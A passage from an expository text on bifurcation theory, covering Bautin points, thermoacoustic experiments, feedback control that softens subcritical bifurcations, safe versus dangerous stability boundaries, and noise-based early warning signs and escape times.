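dr/dt = αr + ℓ₁r³ + ℓ₂r⁵,

where ℓ₂ is the *second Lyapunov coefficient*. Kuznetsov's theorem requires ℓ₂ to be non-zero at the point. It also requires the two parameters to move α and ℓ₁ independently, so that the system can reach every part of the map.

If ℓ₂ is negative, the map above applies, with a jump of √(ℓ₁/|ℓ₂|) and a window ℓ₁²/(4|ℓ₂|) wide. Near a Bautin point, calculations at the target state alone can predict how far the system will jump and how far the parameter must go back to undo the jump. The prediction fails when ℓ₁ is large, because the jump is then too large for a local expansion to describe.

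If ℓ₂ is positive, crossing the soft half of the boundary can soon lead to a hard loss. An example is dr/dt = b₁r − 0.2r³ + r⁵. As b₁ rises through zero, a small stable cycle appears, as in any soft loss. But an unstable cycle surrounds it, and the two merge at b₁ = 0.01, when the radius is 0.32. For larger b₁ the oscillation grows until something outside the equation stops it. When ℓ₁ is only slightly negative, one therefore also needs the sign of ℓ₂ to predict what happens farther from the target state.

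Kuznetsov's formula for ℓ₂ is much longer than the one for ℓ₁ and uses derivatives up to the fifth order, but software can now compute ℓ₂. SciML's *Normal form of the Bautin bifurcation* documents a routine that computes both coefficients and predicts the curve on which the cycles merge. It is still difficult to show that ℓ₂ never vanishes in a model with many parameters. If ℓ₂ does vanish, more than two small cycles may appear. Yu, Zeng and Han (2025), in *Determining codimension of Bogdanov-Takens and Bautin bifurcations via simplest normal form computation*, explain that the main obstacle is often solving the resulting polynomial equations, especially when the parameters must stay positive or within a fixed range.

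### A change of type in the laboratory

A Rijke tube is a pipe with a hot wire mesh inside. Sound in the pipe makes the airflow over the mesh pulsate, so the mesh gives off heat in pulses, which can amplify the sound. Above a certain heater power, the tube produces a loud, steady tone. The same kind of feedback can damage gas turbines and rocket engines.

Etikyala and Sujith (2017), in *Change of criticality in a prototypical thermoacoustic system*, used a horizontal duct one metre long and 9.2 cm square, with the mesh 25 cm from the inlet and air supplied by a compressor. At each of 13 flow rates, from 105 down to 45 litres per minute, they varied the heater power and recorded the sound pressure. They waited 120 seconds at each power for the tube to settle. To keep the acoustic damping constant, they ran the experiment only when a test tone died away at nearly the same rate as before.

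At 100 litres per minute, the tube stayed quiet until the power reached 614.3 W. The sound pressure then jumped by 80 Pa, at least 15 times the average background noise. As the power was lowered, the tone continued down to 573.1 W, so the hysteresis window was about 41 W wide, or 6.7% of the onset threshold.

At 60 litres per minute, the tone began at 335.2 W with a pressure of about 7 Pa, only 2 Pa above the noise. The pressure grew as the square root of the excess power, as expected for a soft loss. When the power was lowered, the tone stopped at 335.8 W, so there was no hysteresis. The loss was soft at flow rates up to 65 litres per minute and hard from 70 upwards. The hysteresis window was very narrow at 70 and widened steadily as the flow increased.

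This is good evidence that a second condition can change the type of a boundary in a real system. It is less clear-cut than the mathematical example because changing the flow rate also moved the boundary. Reducing the flow from 100 to 60 litres per minute made the loss of the quiet state soft, which avoids the jump, but also lowered the threshold power by 45%.

The experiment also does not test the predicted shape of the wedge. Etikyala and Sujith plot the relative width of the window against the Strouhal number, which here is the time air takes to pass the heater wire divided by the period of the sound. This number rose from 0.22 to 0.36 as the flow fell from 100 to 60 litres per minute. They fit a power law with exponent −5.86, which never reaches zero. Extrapolated from the measurement at 100 litres per minute, it gives a window just over 1 W wide at 60, where they found none. Near a Bautin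 point, the width should instead vanish as the square of the distance from the crossover. Their model behaves this way because it uses the amplitude equation above with a cubic coefficient that reaches zero at a Strouhal number of 0.36, but they chose its constants to match the data only qualitatively.

Etikyala and Sujith cite a 2002 study by Lieuwen that found the opposite pattern to the tube's in a combustor, with soft losses at high inlet velocity and hard ones at low velocity. Thonti, Sudarsanan and colleagues later studied turbulent flames in *Metamorphosis of transition to periodic oscillations in a turbulent reactive flow system* (2024), varying the ratio of fuel to air to see how the transition to oscillation itself changes.

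### Changing the type on purpose

A change in flow rate can accidentally change the type of a boundary, and a controller can be designed to do the same. Chen and his co-authors trace the systematic study of *bifurcation control* to two papers by Eyad Abed and Jyun-Horng Fu. The first, *Local Feedback Stabilization and Bifurcation Control, I. Hopf Bifurcation* (1986), deals with the loss of a target through oscillation. The second, *Local feedback stabilization and bifurcation control. II* (1987), deals with bifurcations in which a single real eigenvalue reaches zero. They calculate a suitable feedback from the series expansion of the system's equations, without first reducing the system to its centre manifold.

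The principle is easy to see in the equation dx/dt = μx + x³ − x⁵. Suppose a controller measures x and adds −kx³ to the right-hand side. The equation becomes

dx/dt = μx + (1 − k)x³ − x⁵.

This is the amplitude equation with b₂ = 1 − k. The threshold stays at μ = 0 because the slope of kx³ at zero is zero. The boundary is soft once k exceeds 1. Weaker feedback also helps. Setting k = 0.8 reduces the jump from 1 to 0.45 and the window from 0.25 to 0.01.

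Linear feedback, −kx, instead replaces μ with μ − k, which moves the threshold to μ = k. The system keeps its target for longer, but the jump at the new threshold is still 1 and the window is still 0.25 wide. A controller can use both a linear term to postpone the loss and a cubic term to soften it.

Yuen and Bau (1996) did this experimentally in *Rendering a Subcritical Hopf Bifurcation Supercritical*, by their account the first test of Abed and Fu's idea. They bent a pipe into an upright ring, heated it from below and cooled it from above, so the fluid inside circulated. The parameter is the Rayleigh number, a measure of the heating. In their model, steady circulation loses stability at a Rayleigh number of 16 in a subcritical Hopf bifurcation. The flow then becomes chaotic, with irregular oscillations and occasional reversals of direction.

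The hysteresis window in this system is so narrow that Yuen and Bau doubted an experiment could detect it. Chaotic flow can persist only down to a Rayleigh number of about 15.984. Yet the system goes straight from steady flow to chaos. A narrow window goes with a small jump near a Bautin point but need not elsewhere, so window width alone is a poor measure of hardness.

The controller measured the temperature difference between the two sides of the ring and adjusted the heating according to how far that difference deviated from its target. One part of the response was proportional to the deviation and another to its cube. In the model, changing the linear gain from 0 to −1 raised the threshold from 16 to 20.4 but left the loss hard. Changing the cubic gain from 0 to −1 made the loss soft at either linear gain. In the laboratory, the nonlinear controller replaced the chaotic flow with a stable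 periodic oscillation.

The controller left the target state where it was, because the feedback is zero there, but it altered the system elsewhere in ways that a calculation near the target cannot reveal. It replaced the steady flow in the opposite direction with two other equilibria, which exist only for some settings. Yuen and Bau could not rule out that trajectories from some starting states would diverge to infinity in the model, although the limits of a real heater would prevent this.

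### Where feedback fails

Actuator limits can also bring the jump back. Suppose the cubic feedback has k = 2 and the actuator can supply at most 0.002, which it reaches at x = 0.1. As μ rises past zero, the loss is soft at first. At μ = 0.0101 the state reaches 0.1, the feedback can no longer grow, and the system jumps to a state near 1. There a force of 0.002 makes almost no difference, so the system does not return until μ has fallen to about −0.247. Compared with the uncontrolled system, the jump happens at a slightly higher μ and the hysteresis is almost unchanged.

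*Effects of Actuator Limits in Bifurcation Control* studies this problem in jet-engine compressors, where bleed valves release air to control an instability called rotating stall. It derives formulas for how much control extends the usable operating range, given the noise level and the valves' maximum opening and speed. The formulas agree qualitatively with experiments, and the paper concludes that these limits seriously restrict what control can achieve in practice.

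The designer also has to know the system. In the one-variable example, the feedback works only if k exceeds the true cubic coefficient and the feedback is centred on the right target. If it is centred on 0.1 instead of 0, the added term is −2(x − 0.1)³. The expansion of this term contains 0.6x², which pushes x in the positive direction. As μ rises, the state drifts to 0.065 and then jumps to 0.39 at μ = −0.006. This jump is about a third the size of the original, and the state jumps back only at μ = −0.032.

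A *washout filter* avoids this error. It responds to changes in a signal and ignores its steady value, so the feedback vanishes at any equilibrium. Chen and colleagues show a simulation of the convection loop in which Wang and Abed used such a filter with linear and cubic feedback to stabilize the flow. A designer using the filter still needs to know the coefficients. Chen and Gu (2002), in *Local robustness of Hopf bifurcation stabilization*, derive conditions for checking how much uncertainty a given controller can tolerate.

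Another requirement is that the feedback can reach the critical direction. Suppose that the control u acts only on a second variable y:

dx/dt = μx + x³ + xy, dy/dt = −y + u.

Cubic feedback fails here because it makes y about as small as x³, which leaves the product xy too small to offset the cubic term. Quadratic feedback, u = −kx², works because y then settles close to −kx², and the first equation becomes dx/dt = μx + (1 − k)x³. The previous section's example of a misleading shortcut was this system with k = 2, except that the −2x² was part of the system itself. Chen and colleagues state the same pattern for period-doubling, a bifurcation in which a system that moves in steps starts to alternate between two states. In their account, cubic feedback is enough if the control can reach the critical direction, and if it cannot, quadratic feedback is generally enough.

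The result depends on how y affects x. If the coupling is −xy² instead of xy, the linear feedback u = ax makes y settle close to ax, and the cubic coefficient becomes 1 − a². The loss is then soft for any a above 1, and the threshold is still at μ = 0. With a single variable, linear feedback moves only the threshold, but with more variables it can also change the type of bifurcation. Fu and Abed study systems of this kind in *Linear Feedback Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with an Uncontrollable Critical Mode*.

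If the coupling is +xy², the coefficient becomes 1 + a², which is never below 1, so no smooth feedback that keeps the target in place and y stable can make this loss soft. *Feedback Stabilization of Steady-State and Hopf Bifurcations* (Wang and Murray, 1998) gives general conditions under which no such feedback exists, and constructs one when it does.

This method fails on folds for a different reason. In the earlier example, dx/dt = x² − μ, the quadratic term makes the stable state disappear at μ = 0. A cubic feedback −kx³ is too small near x = 0 to prevent this, but further out it makes the system settle at x = 1/k instead of growing without bound. With k = 10 the jump is 0.1, but no finite k reduces it to zero. Linear feedback −cx only moves the fold to μ = −c²/4. Chen and colleagues describe a class of systems in which the control cannot reach one direction and a fold remains whatever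 feedback the designer chooses.

One useful exception is the fold that a slight asymmetry produces in a subcritical pitchfork, dx/dt = h + μx + x³. Adding −2x³ removes this fold and leaves the soft equation with the same asymmetry, so the state moves away from zero smoothly. Cubic feedback works here because the cubic term creates the unstable state involved in the fold.

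## Safe and dangerous boundaries: the general definition and cases that test it

A fold leads to a hard loss but has no first Lyapunov coefficient, so the sign of that coefficient cannot define soft and hard loss in general. A broader definition came from Soviet research on oscillations. According to *Singularities, bifurcations, and catastrophes* (Arnol'd, 1983), Aleksandr Andronov studied how two-variable systems start to oscillate around an equilibrium and published the results in a 1937 textbook. Eberhard Hopf extended part of the theory to any number of variables in 1942, and Western authors named the bifurcation after him.

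Nikolai Bautin introduced the terms *safe* and *dangerous* for stability boundaries. Mustafina's *Safe and Dangerous Bifurcation Points in Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems* cites his 1949 book on the subject. Crossing a safe boundary changes the state only slightly, and slowly moving the parameter back restores the original state. Crossing a dangerous boundary, even slightly, causes a large change that moving the parameter back generally does not undo. Leonid Shilnikov linked dangerous boundaries to bifurcation theory in a 1975 paper, *Theory of the bifurcation of dynamical systems and dangerous boundaries*. Arnol'd calls the two outcomes soft and hard loss, though some translations use "rigid" instead of "hard".

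Bautin's terms combine the size of a change with its reversibility. "Dangerous" also suggests that nobody can predict where the system will end up. Small change, reversibility and predictability often occur together, but any one of them can be absent while the other two are present.

### The test at the boundary

The exact definition concerns only the system at the boundary. A boundary point is safe if the equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* there, meaning that every state that starts close enough to it stays close and eventually returns. It is dangerous if the equilibrium is unstable there, meaning that some states that start arbitrarily close to it still move at least a fixed distance away.

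The ruler equation, dx/dt = μx − x³, shows why this predicts what happens beyond a safe boundary. At μ = 0, a state at x = 0.1 moves inwards at a rate of 0.001. Raising μ adds an outward rate of 0.1μ, which is too weak to reverse the motion until μ reaches 0.01. The same holds at x = −0.1, so for any μ below 0.01, a state that starts between these two points stays between them. Points closer to zero confine the state more tightly but over a smaller range of μ. For points at ±0.01, that range extends only up to μ = 0.0001.

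With more variables, a closed surface around the equilibrium replaces the two points. If the equilibrium is asymptotically stable at the boundary, there are arbitrarily small surfaces that trajectories cross only inwards, and they still cross each surface only inwards after a small enough change in the parameter. A safe loss is therefore reversible, because after a small overshoot the state is still inside the surface, and everything inside returns to the equilibrium once the parameter is back at its critical value.

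At a dangerous boundary, by contrast, even small disturbances grow large, and they still do after a small enough change in μ. In dx/dt = μx + x³ at μ = 0, a disturbance of 0.1 grows to 1 in 49.5 units of time. A tiny change in μ has little effect over so short a time, so the disturbance still grows to about 1. The same is true of any smaller disturbance, although it takes longer to grow and the change in μ has to be smaller.

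The test limits only how far the state moves after a safe loss, so the new motion may be another equilibrium or a cycle. If three eigenvalues reach zero at once, it may even be chaotic from the start, though confined to a small region. In some of these cases, a complete analysis of the bifurcation is unrealistic, and it may only be possible to establish whether the equilibrium is stable at the boundary.

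The definition does not classify every boundary, because an equilibrium can be stable without attracting nearby states. At μ = 0, the equations dx/dt = μx and dx/dt = μ³x − μx³ both reduce to dx/dt = 0, so every state stays where it is. For small positive μ, every nonzero state goes to infinity under the first equation but approaches μ or −μ under the second. The behaviour at μ = 0 does not determine which outcome follows, and the boundary is neither safe nor dangerous in either case. The same is true of the boundary for a pendulum whose friction changes from positive to negative.

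### Why every fold is dangerous

An equilibrium can lose stability by colliding with another state or, as Arnold (1992), in *Loss of Stability of Equilibrium and of Self-Oscillating Modes of Behaviour*, puts it, "by itself". (Arnold and Arnol'd are two spellings of the same name.) With three variables, the two possibilities correspond to two faces of the stability region. The eigenvalues solve

λ³ + pλ² + qλ + r = 0,

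and all three have negative real parts when p, q, r and pq − r are positive. On the face r = 0, one eigenvalue is zero, and the typical result is a fold. On the face pq = r, two eigenvalues are ±i√q, and the result is a Hopf bifurcation.

A Hopf boundary is safe where the first Lyapunov coefficient is negative and dangerous where it is positive. Yumagulov, Mustafina and Ibragimova (2017), in *A study of the boundaries of stability regions in two-parameter dynamical systems*, derive formulas that use the original equations to tell the two types apart, without a change to standard coordinates.

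A fold needs no such calculation. The earlier example, dx/dt = x² − μ, becomes dx/dt = x² at the boundary. A state at −0.1 slowly returns towards zero, but a state at +0.1 goes to infinity within 10 units of time. The equilibrium is therefore unstable, and the boundary is dangerous. Changing the sign of the quadratic term changes only the side on which states escape.

At the subcritical pitchfork, the basin shrinks to a single point, but at the fold it still contains every negative state and has lost only the margin on the positive side. A system at a dangerous boundary can therefore still recover from very large disturbances in one direction.

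Adding a second variable that decays does not change this result. LibreTexts' *Bifurcation of Equilibria I* describes a two-variable fold in which the unstable equilibrium is a saddle. It attracts along one direction and repels along another, so states can still escape.

Arnol'd points out that the two equilibria approach each other faster and faster, and finally at infinite speed. He gives this as the reason an imminent catastrophe is so hard to fight. In the example, the gap between them is 2√μ. When μ has fallen from 1 to 0.01, it has covered 99% of the way to the boundary, but a tenth of the original gap remains and closes over the last 1%.

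Hard loss is therefore a wider category than subcritical bifurcation. It includes every fold, and according to Arnol'd, the number of equilibria in a typical one-parameter system changes only through folds. If a model shows something else, such as a pitchfork, he recommends looking for the special circumstance behind it, which is often symmetry. If there is no such circumstance, the model probably omits a small term that would change the result.

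### One destination or several

A dangerous boundary can have a predictable outcome. Where the system goes depends on the *unstable set*, all the trajectories that lead away from the critical equilibrium. The boundary is *dynamically definite* if these trajectories lead to at most one attractor and *dynamically indefinite* if they lead to two or more.

At a fold of an equilibrium, only one trajectory leads away, so the system usually ends up at the same attractor, whereas at a subcritical Hopf boundary, trajectories spiral out over a whole surface. If two attractors lie beyond the Hopf boundary, neighbouring spirals can end at different ones, so a tiny difference in the starting state can determine which one the system reaches.

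This distinction is independent of the one between safe and dangerous, and all four combinations occur in simple systems:

| | Definite | Indefinite |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Supercritical Hopf | Supercritical pitchfork |
| Dangerous | Fold with one distant attractor | Subcritical pitchfork with a −x⁵ term |

The outcome of a fold is not always definite. In a system that moves in discrete steps, the state jumps from point to point along the exit path. If that path crosses back and forth over the border between two basins, the final outcome depends on exactly where the state lands. Symmetry can also create two possible outcomes. For example, a driven pendulum whose swing grows until it reaches the top may start to rotate either clockwise or anticlockwise.

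The equations near the target state are enough to classify a boundary as safe or dangerous, but classifying a dangerous boundary as definite or indefinite requires following the escaping trajectories to their attractors.

### When only one side is possible

The *transcritical bifurcation* has the standard form

dx/dt = μx − x².

Its equilibria are x = 0 and x = μ. The target state, x = 0, is stable for negative μ and unstable for positive μ. The other equilibrium has the opposite stability, so the two exchange stability when they meet at μ = 0.

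At μ = 0 the equation is dx/dt = −x². Positive states return to zero, but a state at −0.1 goes to minus infinity within 10 units of time, so the boundary is dangerous by the definition.

But x often stands for something that cannot be negative. Suppose it is the share of a population with an infection that people catch at rate β and recover from at rate 1, without becoming immune. A standard model is

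dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − x = (β − 1)x − βx².

The disease-free state loses stability at β = 1. At β = 1.01 the infected share settles at 0.0099, and if β falls back below 1, it returns to zero. The change is therefore still small, reversible and predictable. It is even smaller than in a soft pitchfork, because it is proportional to the amount by which β exceeds 1 rather than to the square root of that amount.

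The definition gives the right answer if "nearby states" means only states that the system can reach. Here the dynamics impose this restriction, because x = 0 is an equilibrium at every β and no trajectory crosses it. Some boundaries are still dangerous under the same restriction. In dx/dt = μx + x², an unstable equilibrium at x = −μ approaches zero from the positive side as μ rises toward zero, so the loss is hard for positive x too.

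### A large change that reverses

A fold on a circle separates size from reversibility. Let an angle θ follow

dθ/dt = ω − sin θ.

For ω between 0 and 1, the angle settles at a stable equilibrium below 90 degrees, and an unstable equilibrium lies above 90 degrees. The two meet at 90 degrees when ω = 1. For larger ω, the angle keeps increasing.

At ω = 1, a state just past 90 degrees goes all the way round the circle and approaches 90 degrees from below. Because it travels to the far side of the circle before returning, the equilibrium is not stable and the boundary is dangerous. Yet there is no hysteresis, since the rotation stops at the old resting position as soon as ω falls below 1. There is also only one possible destination.

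Even the large change is hard to notice near the boundary. At ω = 1.0001, one turn takes about 444 units of time, and the angle spends 98% of it within half a radian (29 degrees) of its old resting position. An observer would see the system nearly always at its target, with rare, brief excursions. Whether this counts as losing the target depends on whether the target is defined to allow such excursions.

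The same boundary is safe in the other direction. If ω falls through 1, the rotating system slows down and settles at a point on its former orbit.

### A small change with lasting consequences

The supercritical pitchfork, dx/dt = μx − x³, is safe but indefinite. The state moves to √μ or −√μ, and the equation does not determine which. At μ = 0.01 the two states are only 0.2 apart, so it hardly matters which one the system reaches, but the gap grows with μ and is 2 at μ = 1.

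A small bias near the boundary can determine the outcome. With a constant 0.001 added to the right-hand side, a slow rise in μ takes the state to the positive branch. Reversing that outcome at μ = 1 requires lowering the constant to −0.385, 385 times the size of the original bias. The positive state remains stable until then, when it has fallen to 0.577. It disappears there in a fold, and the system jumps to −1.155.

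Close to the boundary, the state therefore still changes only slightly, and the change is still reversible in μ, because lowering μ below zero brings the state back near the centre from either side. Predicting which side the state moves to requires knowing the bias. A soft loss in one parameter can also create hard boundaries in another, because the two bowed states and the folds at which they disappear exist only after the pitchfork.

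### Soft losses that look hard

The definition assumes that the parameter stays fixed while the system settles. A slow drift can delay a soft loss and make it look like a jump. *On Maximal Delay of Stability Loss for Dynamical Bifurcations* (2026) gives conditions for this delay in systems with many variables. The equilibrium must persist and move continuously, one complex pair of eigenvalues must cross the imaginary axis at a non-zero speed, and all other eigenvalues must stay on the stable side.

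A slower drift does not necessarily make the transition gentler. In the linear approximation, halving the speed of the drift doubles the waiting time, but the system leaves the target state at the same parameter value, so the oscillation it jumps to is just as large. The boundary is still safe, because the jump comes from the parameter moving far past it.

The *canard explosion* produces an apparent jump even if the parameter is fixed. The standard example is a van der Pol oscillator with a constant offset:

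dx/dt = y + x − x³/3, dy/dt = ε(a − x).

With ε = 0.01, y changes much more slowly than x. The equilibrium is at x = a, and the system begins to oscillate when a falls below 1. The first Lyapunov coefficient is −1/8, so the boundary is safe, and the predicted amplitude of the oscillation in x is √(8(1 − a)).

At a = 0.9999 the predicted amplitude is 0.028, which is close to the true value. At a = 0.998 it is 0.13, but x swings between about −2 and 2. Most of the growth happens near a = 0.99874, where the amplitude grows from about 0.5 to the full swing as a changes by less than one trillionth.

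The reason is that the cycle can follow an unstable path. If y were fixed, x would settle quickly on the outer parts of the curve y = x³/3 − x and move quickly away from the middle part, between x = −1 and x = 1. The equilibrium lies close to the bend at x = 1. Near the critical value of a, the slow drift carries the state round the bend and along the middle part, and the farther it travels there, the larger the cycle. The effect of any error in a grows exponentially along the way, so following the middle part farther requires a far more exact value of a.

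*Bifurcation Theory*, by Arnol'd, Afrajmovich and colleagues, has a section on "duck solutions" ("canard" is French for duck). In this example, all three properties hold mathematically, since the amplitude is continuous in *a*, there is no hysteresis and there is only one stable cycle. In practice, nobody can set a parameter precisely enough to see the intermediate cycles, so the observed change in amplitude is not small. An engineer who can control *a* to three decimal places sees the system jump from an amplitude of about 0.12 to a full swing.

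### A chain of soft losses

A soft loss of stability can also be followed by others. After a supercritical Hopf bifurcation the system follows a cycle, which has stability boundaries of its own. The cycle may double its period, or it may acquire a second frequency, in which case the trajectory winds around a torus. Each of these changes is safe or dangerous depending on the sign of a coefficient, as for the Hopf bifurcation. The cycle can also merge with an unstable cycle, which is dangerous for the same reason as a fold.

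Some cycles no longer exist at their stability boundary, so the test does not apply to them directly. One example is a cycle that stretches until it touches a saddle. Its period grows without limit as the system approaches the boundary, and the boundary is dangerous because some nearby trajectories escape.

A common population model, in which a value x one year becomes rx(1 − x) the next, gives a simple example of a chain. The resting value, 1 − 1/r, is stable for r between 1 and 3. At r = 3, two steps turn a small deviation u into about u − 18u³, so deviations still shrink and the boundary is safe.

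At r = 3.01 the population alternates between 0.63 and 0.70. The period doubles again near r = 3.45, and at r = 3.5 the population cycles through 0.50, 0.88, 0.38 and 0.83. Further doublings follow at shorter and shorter intervals up to about r = 3.57. At r = 3.6 the population varies irregularly between 0.32 and 0.90. The old resting value, now unstable, is 0.72.

Every doubling in this chain is soft, and slowly lowering r reverses the doublings one by one. Each doubling changes the state only slightly, but the total change over the chain is not small. The range of values remains predictable, but individual values in the chaotic regime can be predicted only a short time ahead.

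Arnol'd describes chains of soft losses of stability as one route from smooth to turbulent flow. On another, hard route, the turbulent attractor develops far from the smooth flow. He adds that this can happen while the smooth flow stays stable, if its basin of attraction shrinks as the *Reynolds number* (a measure of how strongly a fluid's inertia outweighs its viscosity) rises. The test does not detect this case, because the system never crosses a stability boundary.

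### The fragility of good things

With several parameters, the stability boundary can have corners, edges and spikes. Arnold's *principle of the fragility of good things*, the subject of a short chapter in *Singularities of the Stability Boundary* (1986), is that the stable region typically lies on the narrow side of these features. A small parameter change from there in a random direction is therefore more likely to lead to instability than to stability.

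Corners point this way because stability requires every disturbance to decay. Suppose a system has two independent directions in which disturbances decay at rates a and b. It is stable only if both rates are positive. At a smooth part of the boundary, such as a = 0 with b = 1, half of all small changes in a and b make the system stable, but at the corner a = b = 0 only a quarter do.

The stable region can take up much less than a quarter of the nearby parameter space. In the three-variable example, stability requires p, q and r to be positive and r to be less than pq. When p and q are small, their product is far smaller, so r is limited to a narrow range. In a cube where each parameter runs from −s to s, the stable share is s/32 for s up to 1, which gives 0.3% at s = 0.1 and 0.03% at s = 0.01.

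Such shapes occur in mechanical systems. *Brouwer's problem on a heavy particle in a rotating vessel* (2010) finds a stability region bounded by a *swallowtail*, a surface with a sharp spike. The states that are stable at high rotation speed lie inside the spike. At its tip, the region is tangent to only one direction, that of increasing rotation speed.

Another common shape is *Whitney's umbrella*, a surface that narrows to a line at one point and opens out again. *Singularities on the boundary of the stability domain near 1:1 resonance* (2009) describes a stability surface that the Dutch mathematician Oene Bottema had studied, which has two such points. *From rotating fluid masses and Ziegler's paradox to Pontryagin- and Krein spaces* (Kirillov and Verhulst, 2019) reports that Arnold showed in 1971–72 that umbrellas are typical of matrices that depend on parameters.

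Whitney's umbrella explains a result that puzzled engineers for decades. In 1952 Hans Ziegler studied two hinged rods under a load that always pushes along the upper rod. Kirillov and Verhulst (2010), in *Paradoxes of dissipation-induced destabilization or who opened Whitney's umbrella?*, retrace his calculation. Without friction in the joints, the upright position can carry a load of up to 2.086, in units set by the joints' stiffness and the rods' length. With equal friction in both joints, the limit is 1.464 plus a term proportional to the square of the friction. As the friction shrinks to zero, the limit approaches 1.464, not 2.086. For loads between these values, the upright position is stable without friction, but the slightest equal friction in both joints makes it unstable. Bottema explained the discrepancy in 1956, but his paper went largely unnoticed for about fifty years.

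The principle does not imply that stable regions are small, or that a given system is near a corner. Well inside a stable region, every sufficiently small change leaves the system stable. The principle also treats all directions of change as equally likely, which is wrong if a controller steers the parameters away from the boundary.

Nor does the shape of the region determine whether a loss is soft or hard. Take the two independent equations

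dx/dt = −ax + sx³, dy/dt = −by + sy³.

The target state is linearly stable in the same quarter of the (a, b) plane for s = −1 and s = +1, so three-quarters of the directions out of the corner lead to instability. A small step in any of these directions moves the system only slightly if s = −1, but if s = +1 the system leaves the neighbourhood of its target, however small the step.

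## Noise and warning signs before the boundary

Small random disturbances hit every real system, and the way a system recovers from them can show that a stability boundary is near. Recovery slows as the system approaches the boundary, an effect known as *critical slowing down*. The state then strays further from its target and stays away for longer. Both effects are widely used warning signs, but neither shows whether the loss of the target state will be soft or hard.

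The pitchfork with added noise shows why:

dx = (−mx + sx³)dt + σ dW.

Here m is the distance to the boundary (−μ in the earlier sections), s is −1 for a soft loss and +1 for a hard one, and σ is the strength of the noise. Over a short time dt, dW is a random kick with variance dt, independent of all earlier kicks.

### What the usual signs measure

Close to the target, the cubic term is negligible and the equation becomes dx = −mx dt + σ dW. Whatever the value of s, the state then fluctuates around zero with variance σ²/(2m), and readings a time Δ apart have correlation e^(−mΔ). With σ = 0.01, reducing m from 1 to 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 0.007 to 0.022, and the correlation between readings one time unit apart from 0.37 to 0.90.

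*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to estimate the recovery rate, m, from a series of readings. An analyst fits each reading as a multiple of the previous one. This multiple estimates e^(−mΔ), where Δ is the time between readings, so the analyst can calculate m from its logarithm. The procedure assumes that an equilibrium is slowly losing stability, that the noise is weak and simple, and that the data are plentiful. To extrapolate the trend in m, the analyst must also assume that the system is already close to the boundary and that conditions will keep changing in the same direction.

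Warning signs also fail to distinguish supercritical from subcritical bifurcations in oscillating systems. *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions* (Kuehn, 2011) lists the linear approximations for nine types of bifurcation. By its definition, a pitchfork or Hopf bifurcation causes a critical transition only if it is subcritical, but the linear approximation is the same for the supercritical version. The variance grows in proportion to 1/m in both versions, and also on the approach to a Bautin point.

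In the earlier example of a fold, dx/dt = x² − μ, the recovery rate is 2√μ, so the variance grows only as 1/√μ. Du Plessis and colleagues note that if the parameter changes at a constant rate, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly to zero before a fold, whereas the recovery rate itself falls linearly to zero before a Hopf bifurcation. This difference could identify a fold, which is one kind of hard loss, but only if we know how the parameter changes. If the distance to a Hopf boundary shrinks as the square root of the time left, the recovery rate follows the same curve as it does before a fold approached at a constant rate.

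*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) uses this growth in variance to forecast folds. The method checks whether a power law fits the variance clearly better than a straight line. In simulations of a system with two stable states and a fold at 3.08, it gave a warning before the fold in all 100 runs, in one example at 2.70.

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, tested these warning signs on ecological models. In a model of vegetation under increasing grazing, the vegetation suddenly collapses if the land can support a biomass of 10. With a capacity of 5.2 the decline is steep but continuous, and with a capacity of 2 it is gradual and involves no bifurcation. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the gradual one. They also rose before a transcritical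 bifurcation and a Hopf bifurcation that leads to a stable cycle. The signs therefore show that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbances, whether or not it will collapse.

The system's state can sometimes indicate which type of bifurcation is approaching. Kéfi and colleagues note that damped oscillations appear before a Hopf bifurcation, and that at least one variable approaches zero before a transcritical one. Neither sign distinguishes a soft Hopf bifurcation from a hard one.

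The warning signs can also mislead about whether a boundary is near. Du Plessis and colleagues caution that a statistically significant rise in autocorrelation can have causes unrelated to slowing down. According to *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations* (2021), a rise in variance is easy to misinterpret if the noise is correlated in time.

The cubic term slightly changes the variance. The next correction multiplies σ²/(2m) by 1 + 3sσ²/(2m²). With σ = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the variance is 1.5% larger than the linear formula predicts if the loss will be hard, and 1.5% smaller if it will be soft. An observer who knew m and σ exactly could tell the type from this difference, but observers normally have to estimate both from the same data.

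### Escape before the boundary

Noise has a much larger effect on a system that is approaching a hard boundary, because the target's basin ends at x = ±√m. One can picture the state as a ball in a valley whose height at x is

V(x) = mx²/2 − x⁴/4.

The valley floor is at the target, and the two rims, at the edges of the basin, are m²/4 higher. Halving the distance to the boundary therefore reduces the rims' height above the floor to a quarter.

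Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the formula for the mean time that noise takes to push a state over such a barrier. For a barrier of height H, the time is

(2π/√(ab)) exp(2H/σ²),

where a is the curvature of the valley at its floor and b is the size of the curvature at the rim. Here a = m and b = 2m. Since the state can leave over either of two rims, the mean time is half as long:

T ≈ (π/(√2 m)) exp(m²/(2σ²)).

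With σ = 1, this gives a wait of about 1,650 units of time at m = 4 and about 8 at m = 2, so halving the distance here shortens the wait by a factor of about 200. At m = 10 the wait is about 10²¹, so escape is practically impossible.

The formula for T, the time to leave for good, is accurate only when the barrier is high compared with the noise. The time to first reach a rim should be half as long, because a state on the rim is about as likely to fall back as to go over. Solving for this time numerically gives about 970 at m = 4 and 5.3 at m = 2, which is 58% and 65% of T instead of 50%. In *Early warning of critical transitions*, Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026) compared the formula with numerical results in the same way and multiplied it by 0.6 to match them.

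Escape times vary widely around the mean. For weak noise their distribution is close to exponential, so a system that has survived a long time is no safer than one that has just started. At m = 4, the chance of escape within the next 100 time units is about 6% in either case.

For other noise strengths, m/σ replaces m. With σ = 0.01, the barrier is as easy to cross at m = 0.04 as at m = 4 with σ = 1, but everything happens 100 times more slowly.

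When conditions worsen slowly, the system usually jumps before it reaches the boundary. Suppose σ = 1 and m falls at a steady speed v. Adding up the risk of escape along the way shows that half of such systems have jumped by the time exp(m²/2) has fallen to 0.65/v. For v = 0.001, this happens at m = 3.6. If m falls 100 times more slowly, it happens at m = 4.7, because the system spends longer at each distance.

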